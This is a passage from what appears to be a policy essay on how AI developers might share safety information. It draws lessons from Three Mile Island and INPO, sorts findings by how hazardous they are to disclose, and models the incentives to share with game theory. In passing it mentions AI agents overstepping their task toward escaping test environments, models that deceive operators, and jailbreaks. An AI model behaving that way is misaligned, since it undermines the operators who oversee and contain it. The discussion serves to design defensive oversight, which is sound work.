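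This run ended on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Data on near misses already existed. The NTSB later counted more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other around the airport, but the FAA had not acted on the pattern in time.

### How the Davis-Besse warning got lost

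Nuclear engineers had learned the same lesson in the 1970s. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the supply of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to release the pressure. Derivan (2014), the shift supervisor that day, describes in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* how the valve then stayed open, so the reactor kept losing water.

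The operators misread what was happening because their instruments gave contradictory readings. The pressure was falling, as it would during a leak, but the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure, was rising. They relied on the level, concluded that the system had enough water and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident later found that the incident had no serious consequences.

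On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. This reactor was running at nearly full power. Its operators made the same mistake, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The fuel overheated and part of it melted. Little radiation escaped, but the commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired.

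*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, showed that several people had recognised the danger. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had urged the company in the strongest terms to give operators clear instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, had analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to Babcock & Wilcox and to the industry's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An NRC official had also pointed out that operators were likely to make this error, but nobody passed any of these warnings to the companies that ran the plants.

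A duty to report would not have helped, since both the manufacturer and the regulator had investigated Davis-Besse. The nuclear industry lacked what the commission called "closure". People raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but did not carry them through to a solution or tell those who most needed to know. The TWA crash had a different cause, since the warning never left the first airline. An AI reporting law modelled only on the TWA case could bring the government many reports and still leave other developers uninformed.

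### Inspection by other companies

The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. The President's Commission suggested that the industry could use INPO to set and enforce its own standards, in addition to obeying the regulator's. The Commission also called for a network through which all plants would learn from each other's experience.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies, who spend about two weeks watching people operate and maintain the reactor. An engineer who runs a similar control room can notice bad habits that an outsider would miss, and takes home good ideas for her own plant. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and INPO gives the plant a rating that it does not publish.

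INPO also collects reports of events at individual plants, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends out recommendations. Its inspectors check on their next visit what each plant has done about them. If such a system had existed in 1978, an inspector could have asked the managers at Three Mile Island whether they had changed their instructions after Davis-Besse. Neither ASRS nor the Frontier Model Forum has inspectors who can ask such questions.

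Chief executives feel the pressure most directly at an annual conference. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that INPO shows them a ranking of the plants, from best to worst, in a closed session. An executive with a plant near the bottom has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could ruin them too. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this shared risk. He regards INPO as a surprisingly successful case of industry self-regulation.

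Insurance ties the companies together financially. A mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers essentially all the property of US nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). Its policyholders own it, so they share the cost of each other's accidents. The NRC requires them to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. It introduced a requirement of this kind after Three Mile Island, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. People in the industry often say that a poor INPO rating raises a plant's premium. This is plausible, but the ratings are secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much difference they make.

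Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner to change its management, and the top executives left the following year. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

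### What secrecy costs

INPO's secrecy presumably makes its inspectors franker and plant staff more willing to talk to them. But people who live near a reactor cannot find out how it was rated. Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, sued the NRC for INPO reports it held. The group lost in 1992, largely because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

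Critics also feared that the regulator would come to depend on the industry's judgment. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO chose its quotations to make a case, but the danger is real, because an agency that relies on private inspections may lose the staff and knowledge to check them.

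In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The damage had gone unnoticed even though INPO had been inspecting American plants for more than two decades, and the NRC had let the owner postpone a check of the lid. No American power reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. However, INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also imposed many new rules after that accident and companies improved their training and control rooms.

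The NRC does publish its own inspection reports, so the public gets some information about reactors. The President's Commission had wanted the regulator's reviews of each operator to be open. If AI developers copied INPO's confidential ratings and no regulator published its own findings, the public would learn much less about those developers than it does about reactors.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

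AI developers partly meet the first condition, a recipient that people trust because it cannot punish them. The Frontier Model Forum cannot fine its members, and their agreement allows recipients to use shared information only to make AI safer and more secure. The Forum resembles INPO more than NASA because it belongs to the companies that share information through it. By the Forum's own account, sharing led to concrete improvements in its first year. Engineers at AI companies have no close equivalent of ASRS, where they could report a near miss without going through their employer's lawyers.

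Developers also depend on each other's safety to some extent, because a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them and frighten away customers. But most nuclear utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they could help each other without losing business. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one company may benefit when another is embarrassed. They also have no mutual insurer that would make each of them pay for the others' accidents.

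An INPO for AI would have a weaker regulator behind it. A nuclear company needs a licence to run a reactor, and the NRC can shut the reactor down. American AI developers need no licence to run a model, although some newer laws provide for fines. An INPO for AI could therefore criticise a careless developer for years, as the original did at Peach Bottom, and no regulator would have the power to shut down the developer's models.

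AI also lacks an equivalent of the NTSB, a permanent body that can demand evidence after an accident without having to defend its own past decisions as a regulator. Independent investigators uncovered the earlier near miss in the TWA case and the ignored memos in the Three Mile Island case, both of which the companies involved had little reason to publicise. After an AI incident, outside investigators usually need the developer's consent to see its logs.

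Even with these institutions, near misses would be harder to recognise in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. Two aircraft a few hundred feet apart are too close, and a relief valve that stays open has failed. But if an AI agent opens a file it did not need for its task, this may be harmless or the first step towards breaking out of its test environment. This uncertainty is one reason people disagree about whether reporting near misses should be compulsory.

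Aviation and nuclear power could also draw on mature engineering. Engineers who studied the Davis-Besse incident understood why the water level was misleading, and a clear instruction to operators would have prevented the same mistake at Three Mile Island. The reactors changed slowly, so the lesson was still valid 18 months later. An AI developer may be unable to explain why its agent left its task, and may have replaced the model before anyone has studied the report.

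Near misses are easier to reproduce in AI than in nuclear power. Nobody could safely restage the Davis-Besse incident in a reactor at full power, but an AI developer that receives a good description of a near miss can recreate the situation in an isolated test environment and run it hundreds of times on its own model. The developer can find out whether its model behaves the same way without fully understanding the original failure.

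## What should be shared, and with whom

A description detailed enough for one AI developer to recreate another's near miss could also help someone cause the same failure on purpose. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for information that may be harmful to share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such hazards are one reason it is hard to assess how much AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

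The details that help a rival check its own model may also reveal trade secrets, so a developer has to decide whether to share and how much detail each recipient needs.

### Seven kinds of information

The Frontier Model Forum groups information about AI risks into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The table uses narrower categories because the right recipient often depends on finer distinctions.

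| Kind of information | Who can act on it | What a leak could do | How fast it ages | How much detail the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack methods and jailbreaks | Developers whose models may have the same flaw | Give attackers a working method | Exact wording in days or weeks, the technique in months | Developers need the wording; businesses using the model need only a workaround |
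| Threat actors | Developers, data centre operators, security agencies | Alert the group, expose an intelligence source or harm someone wrongly accused | Accounts and addresses in days, habits in months or years | Identifying details and behaviour, rarely the whole case file |
| Dangerous capabilities found in testing | Agencies and industries that protect likely targets, other developers | Show attackers what to try and rivals what is possible | Remains true of the model, but the time to prepare runs out | What the model can do, how reliably and at what cost |
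| Near misses and control incidents | Companies that build or use similar agents | Reveal gaps in containment, invite lawsuits | Details of one model in months, lessons about the set-up more slowly | The sequence of events, the agent's permissions and what stopped it |
| Test methods and results | Government and outside evaluators, other developers | Help someone draw out the capability, or let developers train models to pass | Months, as models outgrow the test | Enough to repeat the test and interpret the result |
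| Safeguards that worked | Other developers, businesses using their models | Show attackers what they must get around | Until attackers adapt | The design and its measured effect, but not exact filter settings |
| Security weaknesses | The company affected, its suppliers, others with the same equipment | Let a thief copy the model or customer data | Until everyone affected has installed a repair | Full detail for whoever makes the repair, affected versions for everyone else |

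The times are rough estimates. Gekker and colleagues observe that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months, because models and the ways people use them change quickly. They advise designers of sharing systems to put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. A two-line warning that a jailbreak works on several models may be more useful on the day of discovery than a full analysis six weeks later.

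If tests show that a model can break into well-defended networks, the result stays true for as long as the model exists. But training an equally capable model gets cheaper over time, so less careful developers and hostile governments eventually build one too. Defenders who hear of the capability early can prepare before then.

People design test methods to make AI safer, but to find out the worst that a model can do, testers have to draw out what it is capable of, for example by giving it better tools or additional training. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), countries share an interest in some of this research, but methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

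Sharing too little can also mislead evaluators. When a model does not answer a dangerous question, an outside evaluator may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or has instructions to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that seeing those instructions would help the evaluator tell which. The company has to weigh a more accurate evaluation against the risk that the evaluator leaks the instructions.

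*AI Integrity* recommends that developers exchange threat information with data centre operators as well as security agencies. An operator could notice an intruder on its network before the developer whose model runs there does.

### One capability in four versions

Suppose that before a developer releases a new model, its testers discover that the model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls water treatment plants and exploit them with little human help.

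The developer can report the individual flaws to the software's makers through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the makers can patch them. Patching doesn't remove the model's capability, because the model can look for more flaws. The developer could describe that capability in four ways, each less detailed than the one before.

**The full technical record** contains the testers' prompts, the tools they gave the model, a log of every attempt and the flaws the model found. A government evaluator needs most of this to repeat the test and check whether the developer has exaggerated or played down the result. Anyone who stole it would get a list of ways into water plants and, with access to a similar model, instructions for finding more. Only a few named people should receive this version, under a label such as TLP:RED.

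**The redacted finding** includes the kind of equipment the model attacked, how often it succeeded, how long it took and how much help it needed. It leaves out the prompts and the flaws. Another developer can use this information to decide whether to run a similar test, and a security agency can use it to judge how urgent the problem is.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a set of tests that measures how much hazardous biomedical detail AI models reveal, shows one way to redact well. The public version replaces restricted names, quantities and procedures with abstract placeholders. It is released with the scoring rules, the analysis code and the overall results, so other researchers can check the method without receiving a dangerous prompt. However, redaction offers less protection against an expert, and a person who already has a capable model may need to know only the type of equipment to work out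 the redacted details.

The water companies should receive **the warning without the method**. They need to know that attacks on certain control systems may soon become easier, and that they should disconnect those systems from the internet, install patches and practise running the plant by hand. They can do this without knowing how the model works. But a plant manager cannot tell whether a warning without evidence is serious, so it will be more credible if it comes from an agency whose staff have seen the full record.

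**The public summary** says that tests found a strong ability to attack industrial systems, and that the developer has informed the authorities and restricted access to the model. Journalists and legislators can then ask what the company and the government are doing about the risk. Other developers learn little from this version. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on their 2023 promises, counted information as shared with other companies only if it went beyond public disclosure.

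A biological capability would be harder to describe accurately in any of the four versions. Studying weapons directly might break treaties or national security laws, so researchers often test whether a model helps with a similar but harmless task, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that much of the relevant data is classified. Even the full record might therefore show only that a model is good at a harmless procedure. The warning would have to make clear that the danger is inferred, or officials might treat it as demonstrated.

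### Sending findings through a coordinator

A 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities describes how a finding like this could reach the people able to defend against it. A dual-use capability can be used for both harm and protection. For example, a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the engineers who write patches. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and is loosely based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Finders discover a capability, a coordinator receives and sorts the reports, and defenders act on them.

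In the water example, the developer is the finder, though an outside evaluator or a whistleblower could also report the capability. The developer fills in a standard form that identifies the model, lists the tests and their results, and describes the planned safeguards. The form omits the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because the coordinator does not need them and they are what a competitor or a spy would most like to steal.

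The coordinator, preferably a government office, would work out what kind of risk the report concerns and forward it to a working group led by a suitable agency. The suggested leads are CISA for attacks on infrastructure and the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons. For an infrastructure risk, CISA would check the developer's result and, if it was alarming, alert the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer would strengthen its security to prevent theft of the model. Government agencies and the developer would then use the model to search for flaws in water plants and other infrastructure, and get the owners to fix them.

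A similar story ends a year later, when a hostile state builds a comparable model and its attacks achieve little. This outcome is fictional and meant to explain the idea, so it is not evidence that the system would work. The story does illustrate that success depends on defenders gaining time, which they do only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get access to a model that has it. If the developer announced the finding and then released the model for anyone to download, defenders would lose that time.

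Water companies might need more than a year, because many have few security staff and their equipment can stay in use for decades. It is also unclear when the developer could safely publish, because no single repair would make every water plant safe from a model that keeps finding new flaws.

The coordinator also depends on developers to report. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind promises only to "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A company that trusted its own safeguards might decide that the water finding did not qualify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this approach to sharing test results a score of 50%, partly because the company can choose what to include. To close this gap, the 2024 proposal calls for Congress to make reporting compulsory.

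The paper estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the upper end, that is about 67 reports per employee. The office could stay small only by accepting reports on a narrow range of serious capabilities and handling trusted evaluators' reports first.

Several agencies already protect infrastructure from hackers, but none is obviously responsible for defending against a model that deceives its operators or acts outside their control. The 2024 plan would assign reports of these capabilities to a team inside the coordinator's office. This was a minor part of the plan at the time, but after the break-in at Hugging Face it looks like one of the hardest parts to get right.

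### Sorting information by trust

The 2024 proposal covers the United States but not how to warn other countries, whose water plants may use the same software. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what governments should tell each other through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The British and American institutes know more than most others because they have closer access to leading AI companies. An international network links them to institutes in countries without such companies.

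Thurnherr asks whether information that would be useful to share includes commercially sensitive details, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the whole network. If either answer is yes, it should withhold it from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Otherwise, it should decide case by case.

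| Tier | Examples | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Definitions of AI incidents, standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, lessons on running an institute | Share with the network by default |
| "Gray area" | Test results shared after a model's release, detailed evaluation methods, early research, forecasts of future capabilities | Decide case by case |
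| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Withhold from the network, perhaps share with one ally |

Thurnherr's main worry is leaks. Detailed evaluation methods could help a malicious person draw out the same capabilities, and leaked results could point that person towards an approach they would not otherwise have tried. Developers might also stop cooperating with an institute that passed on their secrets, and an institute without legal powers could not make them resume. These arguments are reasonable, but she cites no actual leak from the network, so it is hard to say how likely one is.

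Under this scheme, the full record of the water capability would belong in the high-trust tier. The redacted finding contains test results, so it would also belong there until the model's release, then move to the gray area. This timing protects the developer's commercial lead, but foreign defenders might not learn of the capability until customers, and perhaps attackers, could already use the model.

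The warning without the method is easier to share. It contains no commercial secrets, and a leak would give attackers little they could use. An institute could therefore send it to the whole network before release, even though it is based on high-trust results. Thurnherr recognises that her categories are broad and that much depends on the level of detail. Her two questions are more useful when an institute applies them to each version of a finding.

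More seriously, her list of benefits covers agreement between institutes, trust, and their capacity to do research, but omits whether the recipient could prevent an attack. A country whose cities depend on the vulnerable control systems has a stronger claim to the warning than one that uses different equipment, even if both are equally good at keeping secrets. The 2024 proposal handles this better because it starts with the question of who can build a defence.

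A later group of experts combined the two approaches. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed risk models, which estimate how an AI capability could lead to harm. Participants favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on a recipient's security clearance and legal mandate, which roughly indicate whether the recipient can keep the information secret and has an official use for it.

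Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its numbers. In the water case, the structure would be the steps from finding a flaw to interrupting the supply. Many utilities could use it to see where to stop an attack. The estimated chance of success at each step would be more sensitive and might apply only to particular plants.

### Wide or narrow release

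The case for narrow release begins with arithmetic. If each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *p* of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that it leaks is about 6% when six companies have it and about 63% when 100 organisations do. Real recipients are not equally careful, but the calculation shows why a jailbreak that six developers can safely discuss may be unsafe to share in a large network. A central store of such secrets would also attract thieves, so Gekker and colleagues want its operators to protect it as a high-value asset.

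Sharing information with fewer recipients also limits noise. A water company that received every AI developer's test results would have the same trouble with noise as the participants in Automated Indicator Sharing. Companies that fear a penalty for not reporting may make this worse by reporting everything.

Sharing information about a risk widely lets more people defend against it. The developer does not know every company that uses the vulnerable equipment, and an outside researcher may find a better protection than the developer's own. Wide sharing also makes the developer accountable. If only the company and a few officials know about a dangerous capability, nobody else can question their decision to release the model anyway.

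A team can share its findings with a few people first and include more later, as researchers at Microsoft did. In late 2023, they began studying whether AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that companies that make DNA to order would fail to recognise them. The screening software missed many of the new designs. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers worked with the leaders of two DNA companies and then debated whom else they could safely tell. They decided that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be worth including.

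The team worked confidentially with its partners for 10 months to develop tests and improve the screening software. It published its results in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the improvements. According to the paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the improvements greatly increased detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work like the originals.

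The paper left out some of the data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team sorted this material into tiers by hazard and entrusted it to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. A researcher who wants access must state her identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and she must sign an agreement before she receives anything. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running, which avoids the dependence on yearly government funding that hurt the Multi-State ISAC.

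Before publication, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. The tiers were a compromise. Most public information about how well they work comes from Microsoft itself.

Secrecy was also unusually practical because a fairly small group of companies and software makers could fix the problem without telling their customers. In the water example, thousands of utilities would have to change how they work, so someone would have to warn many of them early. The warning would soon become public, but the prompts and details of unpatched flaws could still be shared only with the few people who need them.

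The argument for sharing information narrowly is strongest for details that would let someone carry out an attack, especially while a small number of companies are still working on a fix. It is much weaker for the fact that a risk exists. That fact helps attackers relatively little, and the public needs it to judge whether a company should release its model. Sharing widely also makes more sense once attackers know the method, because secrecy then mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

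Secrecy becomes less useful with time even if nothing leaks. IBBIS can declassify its data when the risk subsides, and other holders of sensitive findings could similarly decide when to review whether theirs should stay secret. For the water capability, a good time would be when another company releases a model with the same ability. Withholding the method would then protect the plants much less but would still prevent independent engineers from studying it.

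## Why companies hold information back

A developer may know which version of a finding would be safe to share, and with whom, and still decide to tell nobody. Brundage and colleagues (2020) pointed out one reason: the company that speaks up bears the downsides while others benefit. Companies had this problem long before advanced AI. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

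### Free-riding on another company's security

Gordon and colleagues imagine two companies that each want to protect a set of data, such as customer records. Each company chooses how much to spend on security so as to keep its total expected cost as low as possible:

$$\text{expected cost} = P(x,\ \theta y) \times L + x$$

Here *x* is the company's own spending, *y* is its partner's spending and *L* is the loss from a break-in. The partner passes on a fraction θ of what it learns about security, so θ*y* is the part of its spending that helps both companies. *P* is the chance of a break-in, which falls as either kind of spending rises.

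Suppose an ISAC can force both companies to share. In the simplest version of the model, a company can replace its own spending with what it learns from the other. If each company would spend 10 on its own and they share half of what they learn, each can get the same protection by spending only 6.67, because the other's work is worth another 3.33 to it.

Sharing information does not always make companies more secure, because they may cut their own security spending too much in response. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a company that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a break-in rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company is still better off because the saving is larger than the increase in its expected losses. A government that encouraged sharing to protect the power grid might be less satisfied, because break-ins became more likely.

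In the model, if two companies can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither could gain by changing its own choice) is that they share nothing. This is because when one company shares more, the other spends less on its own security and so has less to offer in return. The model excludes damage to reputation and any profit one company might make from a break-in at the other, so neither factor explains the result. Similarly, if an AI developer gave a rival all its test results, the rival might shrink its testing team.

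Gordon and colleagues suggest that the ISAC could charge each company for the other's losses and pay it a fixed subsidy. Each company would then care about the other's losses as much as its own, and if both behaved ideally, the expected charges and subsidies would cancel out. But the ISAC would have to measure every loss and know how each company's spending affected its risk. This is difficult even for a stolen customer list, and more difficult for a jailbreak that mainly harms people outside both companies.

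### When competition encourages sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in their model. Two companies with competing products decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Customers who know that the companies cooperate trust the products more and buy more of them. However, when a company shares news of its security failures, the news may leak and drive customers away. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that this risk is small when the companies share little but becomes serious if they share everything, so the companies share only part of what they know.

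The companies share more when their products are easier to substitute for each other. Close rivals have the most to fear from a price war, even though they also have the most reason to keep secrets. When one company shares useful information, the other's product becomes more attractive, so the other can charge more for it. The first company is then under less pressure to cut its own price. Customers therefore pay for some of what the companies gain by cooperating.

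Large companies also share more in this model, because they benefit from better security on more sales. A company that commits to sharing first can lead its rival to join, and both then earn higher profits than if they had decided at the same time.

All this depends on customers responding well, because the companies share nothing if cooperation reduces demand. AI developers probably cannot count on customers to reward them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers will find it hard to tell how safe a complex AI system is. A bank choosing between two models is unlikely to know that one developer warned the other about a jailbreak. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to advertise that they belong to a sharing group, but much less reason to send it anything useful. Gal-Or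 and Ghose avoid this problem by assuming that companies share truthfully, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Competition can also discourage sharing if security costs rise with sales, because information that lowers a rival's cost per sale lets the rival cut its prices. Some AI safeguards probably have costs like this, since a filter that checks every request costs more to run as more people use the model. A developer would have less reason to explain how to run such a filter cheaply than to warn about a single jailbreak.

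### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Every month, AI developers A and B each find a flaw that may also exist in the other's model. Sending a warning lowers the sender's payoff by *c* = 3 and raises the receiver's by *b* = 10. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, use payoffs of the same form. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

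| | B tells A | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A tells B | 7, 7 | −3, 10 |
| A withholds | 10, −3 | 0, 0 |

A is better off by 3 if it withholds, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so if they meet only once, both withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 7 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the developers expect to deal with each other every month, each can threaten to stop sharing. Let *d* be the weight that a developer gives to next month compared with this month, so that at *d* = 0.9 a benefit of 10 next month is worth 9 today. Suppose B always notices when A withholds, and then excludes A for good. Sharing forever is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) to A, while withholding brings *b* once and nothing afterwards. A therefore keeps sharing if:

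$$\frac{b-c}{1-d} \geq b, \quad \text{which means} \quad d \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

With a cost of 3, *d* must be at least 0.3, so even a fairly impatient company would share. If legal risk raises the cost to 8, *d* must be at least 0.8.

In practice B may not notice, because it does not know what A has found. Suppose B has a chance *p* of noticing each month. Until then A keeps receiving warnings without sending any, which is worth *b*/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)) in total. A shares if:

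$$\frac{b-c}{1-d} \geq \frac{b}{1-d(1-p)}, \quad \text{which means} \quad p \geq \frac{c(1-d)}{d(b-c)}$$

| Cost of telling | Weight on next month needed if withholding is always obvious | Monthly chance of noticing needed if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | about 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.8 | about 0.44 |

At the lower cost, a 1-in-20 chance of discovery each month is enough to keep a patient developer honest, but at the higher cost B would have to notice almost half the time. By raising the cost of each warning, legal risk can therefore leave a group unable to enforce sharing that it could otherwise have enforced easily.

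Permanent exclusion is also too harsh if B can make mistakes. An honest developer that has a 5% chance of being falsely accused each month would have about a 64% chance of being excluded within 20 months. Naghizadeh and Liu use milder penalties. In their two-company example, the company that seems to have withheld information can expect to gain less from future cooperation, and the other can expect to gain more. These adjustments can be smaller if the monitoring is more accurate. They prove that patient companies can sustain nearly full sharing even with imperfect monitoring, but do not determine how patient the companies must be at each level of accuracy.

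The monitor could be a government or a research group that publicly rates how open each company is. In a group of three or more, companies could instead tell each other which members they suspect.

Each message is also more worthwhile in a larger group. If one warning reaches five other developers at the same cost of 3, each of six developers that share gets 47 a month instead of 7. A company can still save 3 by withholding its warning, but it has far more to lose if the others exclude it. The gain would be smaller in practice, since several developers may find the same flaw, and each additional recipient might leak it.

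### What AI developers lose and gain

AI developers probably fear most that a detailed warning will reveal trade secrets and make them lose a technical lead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) stresses that leading AI companies, whatever their stated missions, have an incentive to beat competitors and win market share. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind makes even its promise to inform governments of serious risks subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information".

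*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies that each keep the full benefit of moving faster but consider only their own share of the danger. In its main calibration, removing the commercial prize for leading closes between 39% and more than 90% of the gap between racing and a coordinated pace. The lower figure applies if the companies already consider the whole danger. The paper is about speed rather than sharing, but a large prize for leading also gives a company more to lose by telling a rival anything that might help it catch up. Askell and colleagues caution that being first is not always an advantage, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

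Damage to **reputation** and **share price** is easier to measure, at least in cybersecurity. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies that found companies lost market value after announcing security breaches. These studies concern public announcements, so a confidential warning should do similar damage only if it leaks. Such leaks do happen. In 2003 a hacker intercepted documents from CERT/CC and published details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software. The same year, according to Gal-Or and Ghose, the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT/CC, accusing it of passing NGSS's findings to third parties.

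**Litigation** is a risk even if nothing leaks, because a written warning records what the company knew and when. Someone later harmed by the flaw could use that record to argue that the company reacted too slowly. The warning may also attract **regulatory attention**, especially if an agency treats it as an admission or asks why the company did not report the flaw officially. The **staff time** required is a smaller but more certain burden. Engineers have to describe the flaw, remove sensitive details, get the lawyers' approval and answer recipients' questions, often while still trying to fix the flaw.

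The most direct gain from sharing is early warning of flaws that others have found. A developer also benefits if its warning prevents a disaster for which people would blame the whole industry. But a company can enjoy both gains without contributing, as long as the others keep sharing and do not exclude it. Only companies known to share, however, can earn credit with governments and customers. A developer might hope that officials will trust it more when they write new rules, or that a large customer will prefer it to a more secretive rival.

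### What a sharing body can change

| Cost or gain | What a sharing body can do | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical lead | Ask for less detail and restrict how members use it | The profit from staying ahead |
| Reputation and share price | Remove the source's name and penalise leaks | Rivals' ability to guess the source |
| Litigation and regulatory attention | Collect only the facts that recipients need | The powers of courts and agencies |
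| Staff time | Provide a short standard form and analysts to handle questions | The work of investigating the flaw |
| Early warning | Check warnings and send them to the right members | How many flaws members find |
| Avoiding shared blame | Warn every developer that may have the flaw | What those developers do about it |
| Credit | Confirm which companies contribute | Whether governments and customers care |

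Litigation and regulatory attention are the deterrents that an information-sharing body can control least. Only legislators can create statutory protection for companies that share information, or an antitrust exemption for those that worry about cooperating with competitors.

Some of these measures also conflict. Removing names reduces what a company loses by sending a warning, but it also makes it harder for members to notice who never sends one and prevents the sender from getting credit. If anonymity reduced the sender's loss in the example from 8 to 3, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of noticing a silent member stayed above about 5%. The body's staff could keep a confidential count of each company's contributions and publish only whether the company had met a minimum. A simple count would encourage trivial reports, so someone would also have to judge their quality.

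Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, lose little when others fail to reciprocate, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot when nobody cooperates. The last four correspond to the four results in the table for A and B. A sharing body can most easily improve the −3 that a company receives when it shares information and gets nothing back. It can also reduce the 10 that a silent company receives, by sending warnings only to companies that contribute.

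Trust among companies can grow or collapse by itself, because each company responds to how much the others seem to trust it. Observers generally regard the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs INPO.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats all flaws alike, but a developer may share its minor flaws and hide the one that could ruin it. At *d* = 0.9 and a normal cost of 3, continued sharing is worth 63 to a developer from next month onwards. If it has a 5% chance of being caught for hiding one flaw, its expected loss is only about 3. A flaw that would cost 50 to reveal would stay secret unless the chance of discovery were at least about 80%. A sharing group could look healthy, with many messages from every member, and still miss the most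 serious flaws.

The example also assumes that the two developers contribute equally, which is unlikely if one has a much larger testing team. If A finds a flaw every month and B finds one every four months, A loses 3 a month by sharing and gains an average of 2.5 from B's warnings. A would do better to leave, even if B shared every flaw it found. To keep A, the group would have to offer it something else, such as credit with governments.

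Companies may also stop valuing future cooperation. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round than a repeated game. A company that expects to gain a decisive lead next year has little reason to worry about being excluded afterwards.

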